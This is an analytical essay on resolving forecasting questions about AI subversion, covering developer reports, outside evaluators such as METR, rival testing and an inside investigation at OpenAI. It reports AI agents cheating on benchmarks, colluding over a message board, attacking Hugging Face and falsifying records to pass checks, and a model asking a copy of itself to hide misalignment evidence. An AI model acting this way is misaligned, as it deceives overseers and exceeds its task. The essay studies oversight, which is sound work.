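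That finding depends on how Anthropic converts gains in staff productivity into faster overall progress. Staff using its Mythos Preview model had reported that it made them four times as productive on average. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take roughly a 40-fold gain, ten times what staff reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, with a guess that overall progress would double once researchers worked about five times as fast, which would put the reported gain at four-fifths of what is needed. By October, The Indian Express reports, staff with the most capable internal model were claiming to be about 12 times as productive, which is well past Redwood's figure but less than a third of Anthropic's.

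Neither side has strong evidence, because the staff figures come from informal polls and people are bad at estimating how much a tool helps them. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. But the same survey answer could count as reassuring or not, depending on which conversion Anthropic chose.

Anthropic's other method fits a line to its models' scores on an index of benchmarks that the company maintains. In September, Anthropic estimated in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that progress was at least 1.5 times the earlier rate, and it put the figure at about 1.7 in a later card for Haiku 5.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by thezvi (Mowshowitz's pen name). The estimate rose to 1.9 in November, when METR included models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no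 ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A resolver using the system cards would have put the rate comfortably below two, but counting the unreleased models would have brought it almost to two.

Companies can also rewrite the policy that contains the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models grow more capable. The old version included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

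Imagine a forecasting question, posted in January, on whether Anthropic would break its own policy during 2026. Training on without adequate safeguards would have been a breach in January and could have been permitted in March. Forecasters who had bet on how the company would behave would then have found themselves betting on how it would edit the policy. SB 53 makes a large developer publish any material change to its safety framework within 30 days, with a justification, but doesn't prevent the change. (The rewrite also added something. Charnock and colleagues point out that the new policy commits Anthropic to covering internal models in its risk reports when they may pose greater risks than the public ones.)

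### Choosing the date and whether to publish

Anthropic's August report assessed the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By the time the review came out in November, Anthropic had finished training at least two more internal models, one in August or September and the other in September or October. If a question had asked whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold "by 31 October" and been resolved from the latest risk report, the answer would have been based on evidence three and a half months old.

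SB 53 doesn't close this gap. Its public reports are due when a company deploys a model, so a company that uses a model in-house for six months before release can wait six months to report on it. Many of the most informative documents are voluntary. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, used previously unreported internal data, and the company chose which data to include and when to publish. In November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where the company stood against its policy. If such a report is late, a question that depends on it can't be resolved, and forecasters can't tell whether the delay reflects bad news or something routine, such as a slow legal review.

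Selective publication distorts the record even when every published statement is true. Suppose a company runs ten internal studies of subversion, seven of them reassuring, and publishes five of those seven. An outsider who reads all five will be more reassured than staff who have seen all ten.

### Why an admission counts for more than a reassurance

An invented example shows how much a resolver or forecaster should learn from a developer's statement. Suppose a forecaster gives an alignment claim a 70% chance of being true. If the claim is true, there is a 95% chance that the developer will say so. If it is false, there is still a 60% chance that the developer will say it is true. That 60% includes cases where the company lies, but also cases where it chose a flattering test or looked in the wrong place and found nothing.

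| | Developer says the claim holds | Developer says it does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 | 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 | 0.70 |
| Claim is false | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.180 | 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.120 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.845 | 0.155 | 1.00 |

If the developer says that the claim holds, the probability that it is true rises from 0.70 to 0.665 / 0.845, or about 0.79. That is a small increase for a statement from the only people who have seen the evidence. If the developer says that the claim does not hold, the probability that it is false rises from 0.30 to 0.120 / 0.155, or about 0.77. The admission moves the forecaster much further because a company would rarely make it by mistake. It is eight times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true (0.40 against 0.05), while the reassurance is only about 1.6 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false.

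Suppose a question resolves by whatever the developer says. It will resolve YES 84.5% of the time, so the best forecast is 84.5%, although the claim has only a 70% chance of being true, because forecasters are predicting a company statement. An engineer who knew the claim was false should still forecast 60%, the chance that the developer would say it was true anyway. The resolution would be wrong 21.5% of the time (0.180 + 0.035), while a resolver who knew nothing and always answered YES would be wrong 30% of the time.

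The result depends heavily on the 0.60 chance that the developer would give a reassurance even if it were false. If fear of lawsuits and leaks lowered that chance to 0.20, a reassurance would raise the forecaster's belief to about 0.92, and the developer would be a fairly good resolver. The good-faith exception in SB 53 makes such a drop less likely, because it protects honest mistakes, including many that suit the developer. A second reassurance from the same company adds little if it relies on the same monitor and definitions, since it will repeat the same errors.

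OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, became harder to monitor. This admission is useful evidence because OpenAI had little to gain by inventing the problem. The company relies on reading its models' reasoning to catch misconduct, and customers and regulators would both have preferred the opposite finding. Forecasters should therefore assign a lower probability to Apollo's claim that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. The admission doesn't settle the claim, because reasoning can become harder to monitor while monitors still catch nearly all of the misconduct in it.

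Some admissions deserve a smaller adjustment. A statement that embarrasses a company in front of one audience may please another, as with Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. An admission also reveals little about a company's candour when outsiders already have the evidence. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) mentions an OpenAI blog post that acknowledged pausing some training after its models hacked Hugging Face. The acknowledgement was accurate, but Hugging Face had its own records of the break-in, so OpenAI had little to gain from denying it. It is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would have been as open about an attempt recorded only in its own logs.

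### What developers leave out

CRFM, a research centre at Stanford University, graded OpenAI's disclosures about its o3 and o4-mini models for the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. OpenAI earned a point on one of the first 28 indicators, which cover training data and computing resources, for disclosing the name of its web crawler and how website owners can block it. It earned nothing for the size of its training data, the computing power it used or how long training took.

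Stanford CRFM gave some of the zeros to statements that sound like disclosure. It found no substantive information in OpenAI's statement that its data pipeline includes "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". The index's model answer to the same question names six processing steps. OpenAI also disclosed nothing on whether any independent party has direct access to the training data. A resolver assessing Apollo's claim that training did not incentivize subversion therefore couldn't name, from the public record alone, anyone outside OpenAI who had looked at that data.

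Other developers also withhold information about their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the most capable models are now the least transparent, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released several of the largest models without disclosing their training code, number of parameters, dataset sizes or training time.

There is even less public information about internal use, partly because nobody has defined what developers should report. Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice both touch on internal use but don't specify what companies should disclose about it. Their definition of internal use would cover any model that does "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the company's own AI research or infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. Question writers could sensibly borrow this definition, because a question limited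 to unreleased models would miss subversion by a released model that writes the training code.

They group the missing information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Under usage, for example, a company would say what its internal models do, whether they typically run for seconds or days without a person steering them, and what share of training pipeline changes a human expert reviews. Under mitigations, it would say whether anyone has tried to make the model fool its monitors. They prefer regular reports to system cards because system cards tend to cover only work related to the model being released. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

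The paper also picks out four disclosures that it regards as valuable and cheap enough to come first:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
- what safety mitigations apply to the internal models
- what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how

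All four would help outsiders judge how risky a company's internal use is, but they would not settle the subversion question. The list covers safeguards and capabilities but leaves out incidents, so a company could answer every item fully and honestly without revealing whether a model had ever attempted subversion. Elsewhere the paper says that details of recent incidents, such as a model's attempts to copy itself out of the company's control, would help outsiders judge how often such incidents happen. A question writer who wants to rely on self-reports would need companies to publish the number of incidents and how they searched for them.

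Demanding the count could backfire. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to disclose publicly may discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely, in case they find something they would have to publish. They suggest that companies instead give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements.

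## Relying on outside evaluators who test models or review reports

A question writer who doesn't want to rely on the developer's word can name an outsider as the resolver. One outside evaluator, METR, has assessed AI models since 2023. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* describes it as a donation-funded non-profit that accepts no payment for this work, although AI companies let it use their models for free.

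Outside evaluators who test a model produce evidence that the developer did not choose, but only about the copy they received. Evaluators who review the developer's safety case and some of the private evidence can learn about training and internal use, but mostly by asking the developer.

### How a test before release works

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 followed a common procedure. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final checkpoint and to a version without the usual guardrails, and let METR read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also sent a guide to running the model as a coding agent, along with answers to a questionnaire about its safety claims. METR ran the model on its own software tasks, looked for cheating, and wrote a summary, which OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve.

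OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside tests that the company arranged for GPT-5, covering scheming, deception and the subversion of oversight, as well as skills such as hacking. Some testers could read the model's chain of thought, which OpenAI says let them notice deliberate underperformance that the answers alone might not have revealed. OpenAI also asks specialists to try models on problems from their own fields.

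When a test is too big for outsiders to repeat, OpenAI may ask them to criticise its method. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, it trained them to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate what a criminal might achieve with the weights. METR and others spent several weeks reviewing the procedure. OpenAI changed parts of it and published which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected the rest. Such a record is useful to forecasters because it shows where the company disagreed with its critics.

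Arrangements like these are fairly new. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, when it was still an Alignment Research Center project called ARC Evals, and has since cautioned against calling those tests audits. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, complained that the companies were barely using outside evaluators. The list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* supports his complaint, since it has no entry between March 2023 and August 2024. The list now has 15 entries, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, including every one that covers an American model. The other three cover open-weight models from the Chinese developers of DeepSeek and Qwen.

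### What testers may publish

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with testers. The main contract lets a tester publish its research for non-commercial purposes if the text leaves out OpenAI's confidential information and OpenAI has approved it in writing. Confidential information includes any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, everything that model wrote, and the tester's own findings about it. If OpenAI decided not to release a model because testers had found something alarming, the testers would need OpenAI's permission to say so. A question about that model might then never resolve, even though several people outside the company knew the answer.

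OpenAI says that it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, offers to pay all its testers, and never makes payment depend on the result. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review of its Sol summary would only cover confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But it warned readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information, and told them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same terms in November 2025.

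Anthropic has had even more control over the wording. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its September test of Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic reviewed and edited the draft. METR signed off on the final text, which Anthropic printed in its system card. Outsiders never saw the draft, so they can't tell whether METR was happy with every edit. A question that resolves by "an independent evaluation" should therefore specify whether a text like this counts.

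The scope of that test is a bigger obstacle to resolving questions about alignment. METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It did not try to assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic was complying with its own policy thresholds. METR's test of Sol also concentrated on capabilities, because METR thinks capabilities limit the risk from current models more than alignment does. Neither report gave a verdict that could resolve a forecasting question about alignment.

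### How long testers get

The best collection of testing times is *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with Claude's help, checking some entries by hand. It includes only published durations, so it may not be typical of the industry. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview, seven with an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and three weeks with GPT-5. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave METR ten business days for Opus 5.5, half the twenty that the EU Code of Practice considers appropriate for most evaluations.

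Outside evaluators may have too little time to assess a model, as happened to Apollo Research with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received its first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected that designing suitable experiments would take a long time, so it gave no formal assessment. A forecasting question that depended on Apollo's assessment would have had to be annulled, even though Apollo had the model, the skills and the developer's permission.

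Short tests also lower *d*, the chance that a resolver finds and announces misconduct that happened. A tester with a week can run the scenarios it already has, but has little time to build better ones if the model recognises them as tests. The tester is also more likely to miss rare behaviour, because a week limits how many runs it can do and how many transcripts its staff can read.

### What the final checkpoint can't show

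Testing the finished model, even with unlimited time, would miss anything that happened before it was finished. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made this objection in January 2025, and Apollo has since made it too. METR recommended better monitoring, published policies on how a company decides to scale up its models and handles dangerous capabilities, and stronger protection for whistleblowers, none of which depends on the release date.

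The Sol test shows why the objection matters for alignment in particular. METR saw the model cheat, and OpenAI told it about incidents inside the company, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found this partly reassuring because, if OpenAI could catch this fairly open misconduct, it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

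Misconduct that OpenAI catches is evidence of a problem with the model, but it also shows that OpenAI's monitoring can detect such problems. A fall in reported misconduct could mean that the model has improved or that the monitoring has got worse. METR says outsiders can't check which in the usual sort of pre-release test, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

Testers can reduce the problem by asking for earlier checkpoints, which OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes supplied. The subversion question would remain unresolved, though, because checkpoints contain no record of internal use.

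### When a test result leaves the question open

Some questions stay open even after the tester publishes a number. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR tested Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Sol broke the rules so often that the result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

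| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a forecasting site had asked whether METR would measure a time horizon above 24 hours for an OpenAI model by the end of June, METR's standard method would have given NO and the two other methods YES. METR said it did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement, so a forecaster on the losing side would have had grounds for an appeal. Criteria that named the standard method would have produced a clear NO, but that method's 95% interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, so the answer would have been weak evidence of whether Sol could handle a 24-hour task.

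METR did conclude that Sol's skills in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so even this outside assessment depended partly on the developer. The problem is likely to get worse. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's tests of public models and concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

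A question writer could ask about the cheating itself, which is closer to alignment. Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had found for any public model with its standard agent software. But METR believes that the instructions and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats, so the question would have to specify those as well as the model version.

### Rivals as testers

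Another developer can also test a model. It has the staff and the computing power, and it doesn't depend on its competitor for fees or invitations. In the main example, from the summer of 2025, Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some safeguards for the tests.

A rival has a motive to make the other company's models look bad, and some of the published findings fit that motive. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to go along with simulated misuse, and OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. But Anthropic also found that o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models, and OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions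 conflicted. These favorable findings deserve more weight than the criticisms because, like a developer's admissions about itself, they go against the interest of the company reporting them.

Each company tested the other's models, so either could answer an unfair report with one of its own, which may have kept both fair. The arrangement could also encourage them to go easy on each other. The tests covered only public models, and OpenAI is unlikely ever to let Anthropic read its internal logs. Rivals are therefore useful for checking how a released model behaves under stated conditions, but very unlikely to resolve a claim about internal use.

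### Reviewing the developer's own argument

In October 2025 METR published its first review of a developer's case for its own safety, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. It covers the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1, acting on its own, might contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Several of the nine would count as subversion in Apollo's sense.

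Anthropic showed METR the unredacted report, a draft review by one of its own safety teams, sample data from its alignment tests, and the internal evidence it used to decide that Opus 4 did not cross one of its capability thresholds. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any point in training and that training had not rewarded the model for making its chain of thought look innocent. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

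Such answers are attestations, statements that an assessor may cite without having checked them. METR tried to check some by interviewing staff who had not seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview when it published, and found no substantial inconsistency. Interviews like this are a start, but staff may share the company's mistaken beliefs.

The most useful result came after Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought and METR asked for details. Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The original answer could have been an honest mistake, and Anthropic might have published it if no outsider had asked. METR acknowledged, though, that it had relied on Anthropic's good faith for many claims and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the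 review.

METR agreed that the risk from these models was low. Its main doubt was about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might not need to write out simple misaligned reasoning, especially if training had discouraged it from doing so, and that it might recognise a test without writing anything down. METR considered this unlikely in practice, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities, a reason that will not hold for later models.

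### How METR judged redactions

Readers of a redacted report need to know whether the missing passages matter. METR asked how extensive the redactions were, whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden text affected any disagreement between METR and Anthropic.

For the pilot report, METR found the redactions small and justified. The only ones that affected its assessment concerned the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4 compared with the model before it, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed, and Anthropic did. But METR endorsed the redaction of the computing estimates without being able to verify them directly.

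METR applied the same questions to the report on Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found five redacted passages. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR noted that one of these four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR thought Anthropic could have published some information from one of the passages with little downside. None of the redacted text had much influence on METR's conclusions.

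A reviewer who has read a blacked-out passage can say whether it hides a trade secret or a bad result without revealing the details. This is probably the most valuable thing a reviewer can do for a forecasting site.

### Agreeing with the conclusion and doubting the reasons

During METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it had two major criticisms.

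METR's first criticism was that the alignment tests might not be sensitive enough, because the model could recognise artificial scenarios and the tests had missed some misbehaviour. For example, METR found 19 runs in its own time-horizon tests in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR changed its software and its way of detecting cheating between the two. Its other criticism was that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of what the model could do.

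METR rated its agreement with each of Anthropic's main claims. One claim was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, which is close to what someone resolving a question on alignment would need to know. METR's rating for this claim was "Uncertain". A question that resolved YES if METR agreed and NO if it disagreed would have had no answer, even though METR had seen the private evidence and published its opinion.

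Private answers could also make METR less confident in a report. Anthropic had reported results from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

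METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate scientific research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey of 16 staff on which the argument mainly rested. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. The survey also stated that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold.

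Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, but did not follow up with the 11 who had given the reassuring answer. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR wrote in its March review that all five changed their answers after the follow-up, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR found this mistake only because it later saw more of the private record, which suggests how easily a reviewer can repeat a developer's error.

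METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a whole field. It said it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original report's evidence alone. So "METR agrees with Anthropic" is a poor resolution criterion for whether Anthropic has proved its case. METR agreed with the overall conclusion in all three reviews, and the useful information was in its ratings of the individual claims.

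### Which version of the review counts

Anthropic revised its reports while METR was reviewing them, and METR revised its reviews in response. The table compares how far each review changed and how much control Anthropic had over publication.

| Review | Criticisms METR dropped between versions | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Fell from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant | Review under a confidentiality agreement; it made no changes |
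| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | 6 minor and 2 significant | Review and a general veto; METR reworded one minor point |
| Automated R&D section, May 2026 | 1 minor and 1 significant | Review and a general veto; no redactions |

Many of these changes were improvements in which Anthropic corrected or explained something and METR withdrew its objection. In the revised Opus 4.6 review, METR moved from "Mostly agree" to "Agree" on the claim that Anthropic's current training practices are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. Its rating for the claim about hiding goals remained "Uncertain".

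However, a reader who sees only the last version may think the developer's initial case was stronger than it was. For both 2026 reports, METR published the original and updated versions of its review and recommended the original because it covers the report as METR first received it (METR, 2026, on Opus 4.6; METR, 2026, on automated R&D). The updated automated R&D review took account of corrections that Anthropic was expected to make but had not yet made.

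A question about whether METR found a "significant issue" with the count of survey answers would resolve YES under the original review and NO under the updated one, so the question writer has to choose a version in advance. The original is better for judging how careful the developer was. If the question is whether the claim is true, the updated review is better because it is based on more evidence.

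### Building a case independently

All three reviews began with an argument written by Anthropic. METR distinguishes this from an assessment in which outsiders build their own case about the risk. Outsiders doing an assessment decide which dangers to look for and what evidence to request, whereas reviewers tend to check the dangers the developer thought of.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, was an attempt at an independent assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as they were between 16 February and 16 March, whether or not any of them was about to release a model. METR had access to the most capable models each company was using internally at the time, so this approach deals with the final-checkpoint objection better than a pre-release test does. METR also intends to repeat the assessment periodically, which would suit forecasting questions with fixed dates.

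The publication terms were also better. The companies could redact or anonymise their private information but had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR acknowledged that any company could leave the exercise silently at any point before approving the use of its private information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and companies removed several interesting details without any note. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It said its need for good working relationships had affected these choices.

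The silent exit, in which no report appears, is the worst of these for a resolver. Suppose three assessments in ten would turn up something worrying, and that a company would stop half of the worrying reports and none of the clean ones. Suppose also that innocent reasons, such as lack of time, prevent one report in five from appearing. With these invented figures, an outsider who knows that an assessment took place but sees no report should raise their estimate of the chance of a worrying finding from 30% to about 56%. A resolver who answered NO because no report appeared would be treating evidence of a worrying finding as evidence against one.

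If a company can leave without anyone knowing that it had joined, outsiders can't make even this inference. This was less of a problem with Anthropic's general veto over the Opus 4.6 review, because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if the review never came out. Question writers could require the assessor to announce at the start which companies are taking part.

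METR's next independent assessment examined one company, Anthropic, in more depth. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. NDTV reports that METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's team had some disagreements about the evidence. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

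METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a statement that ETV Bharat reprints, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing what was driving the speedup would help other developers go faster and worsen the risks METR was worried about. He has a point, but the redactions also protected Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed.

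Negotiating over what to publish also takes up evaluators' time. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who had just run a long assessment of several companies complains that evaluators like METR must justify in advance every piece of information they want to share. Evaluators who need permission for each fact will tend to request the ones that support their main conclusions. A forecasting question about anything else, such as the number of incidents of a particular kind, may depend on a figure that the evaluator saw but never asked to publish. A question writer can reduce that risk by asking the evaluator, before the assessment begins, to request permission to publish the figure.

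## Relying on evaluators who work inside the company

METR's reviewers worked mostly from documents and answers that Anthropic sent them, so they relied on someone at Anthropic to think of the right document. An evaluator who works inside the company with access to its systems can look for evidence that nobody thought to send. Anthropic began to offer this kind of access in October 2026, and OpenAI announced a narrower version in November. Before that, three researchers spent six days inside OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and they were unusually open about what they could and couldn't do.

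### The investigation at OpenAI

The attack grew out of a test in early July, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw and bring back a "flag" as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and mostly shared ideas for cheating. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the program that scored them worked.

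Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, who was under contract to METR. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July, then invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. They published the report on 26 August.

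OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and to seven questions, including how the agents had worked together and why they had joined an attack that they recognised as outside their task. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. OpenAI also wrote its own report on the attack, which the team did not see before publication and was not asked to confirm. A forecasting question that relies on OpenAI's account "as verified by METR" would therefore assume a check that METR did not carry out.

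METR took no payment. It did accept about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for the use of OpenAI's models, to run its experiments.

The team could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI had the right to redact any other information that wasn't already public. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. The team also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. According to the statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from removals noted in the text.

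In return, the team saw evidence that outside testers almost never see. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. In about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, agents falsified records, always on a small scale, to get past a check they wrongly believed existed.

Most people would probably call that an attempt to undermine oversight. A strict reader of Apollo's claim about internal use could object that the agents were taking a test, and that a benchmark's scorer isn't a mechanism for aligning or controlling a model. Someone writing a question about subversion should decide in advance whether test runs count and whether deceiving a grader counts.

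This kind of investigation can support a YES much more easily than a NO. The team analysed only agents that had used the message board, so the results don't show how often the tens of thousands of other agents misbehaved on their own.

### What six days left open

The three investigators would have had about eight minutes per transcript even if they had spent ten hours a day on site only reading transcripts. The transcripts were extremely long, so the team delegated much of the reading to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote on X that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). He also said that researchers lacked good ways to understand what large groups of agents are doing and why.

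Some of the report's numbers are rough for this reason. The software that sorted messages into categories distinguished so poorly between attempts to trick the scorer and attempts to tamper with logs that the team merged the two categories. To estimate how far one agent had organised the others, the team examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine (30%) had received assignments that originated with it. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

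The return visits made a large difference. On the second, the team cleared up questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together. For the third, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts because the team had pointed out gaps. The team had also assumed that "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. Even then, a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data, and the team couldn't explain why so many agents had stopped early on 12 July.

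The original plan included none of these extra days. Wijk and colleagues describe OpenAI as very forthcoming, and the record supports them, since the company invited them back twice in the middle of a crisis, the second time to give them the fuller data. A less helpful company could have stopped after two days, and the public would still have received a report by the same three people, possibly with the misreading of "PHASEONE" still in it.

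Mother Jones concludes that the investigation was "not exactly a complete study". The magazine discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI, but the investigators had already admitted to most of the weaknesses the magazine describes. Their report is strong evidence that certain things happened, but weaker evidence of how common they were.

It also can't explain why OpenAI's training produced agents that behaved this way, because training was out of scope. On 28 July, the day before the first visit, METR published a post on the questions a thorough outside investigation of misbehaving agents should answer and the access it might require. In October it proposed that outside experimenters should ideally be able to use a company's code and infrastructure much as an employee studying similar questions would, including the training code and the tools for simulating an agent's surroundings.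 To help explain the cheating, an investigator with that access could remove the impossible tasks, rerun the agents and see whether they still cheated.

### Needing to be invited back

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, while writing, they knew their report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their substantive claims.

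The evaluators deserve credit for the admission, and there is no sign that they got a fact wrong to please OpenAI. The pressure to please the company matters most when a finding could reasonably go either way. For example, a resolver may have to decide whether tampering with a test record counts as subversion, and one who hopes to be invited back next year has a reason to choose the milder answer. Precise resolution criteria help because they leave fewer such choices to the resolver.

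Funding from outside the company removes only part of the pressure on evaluators, because they still depend on the company for evidence. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it has little need for OpenAI's money, but only OpenAI can supply the logs it needs.

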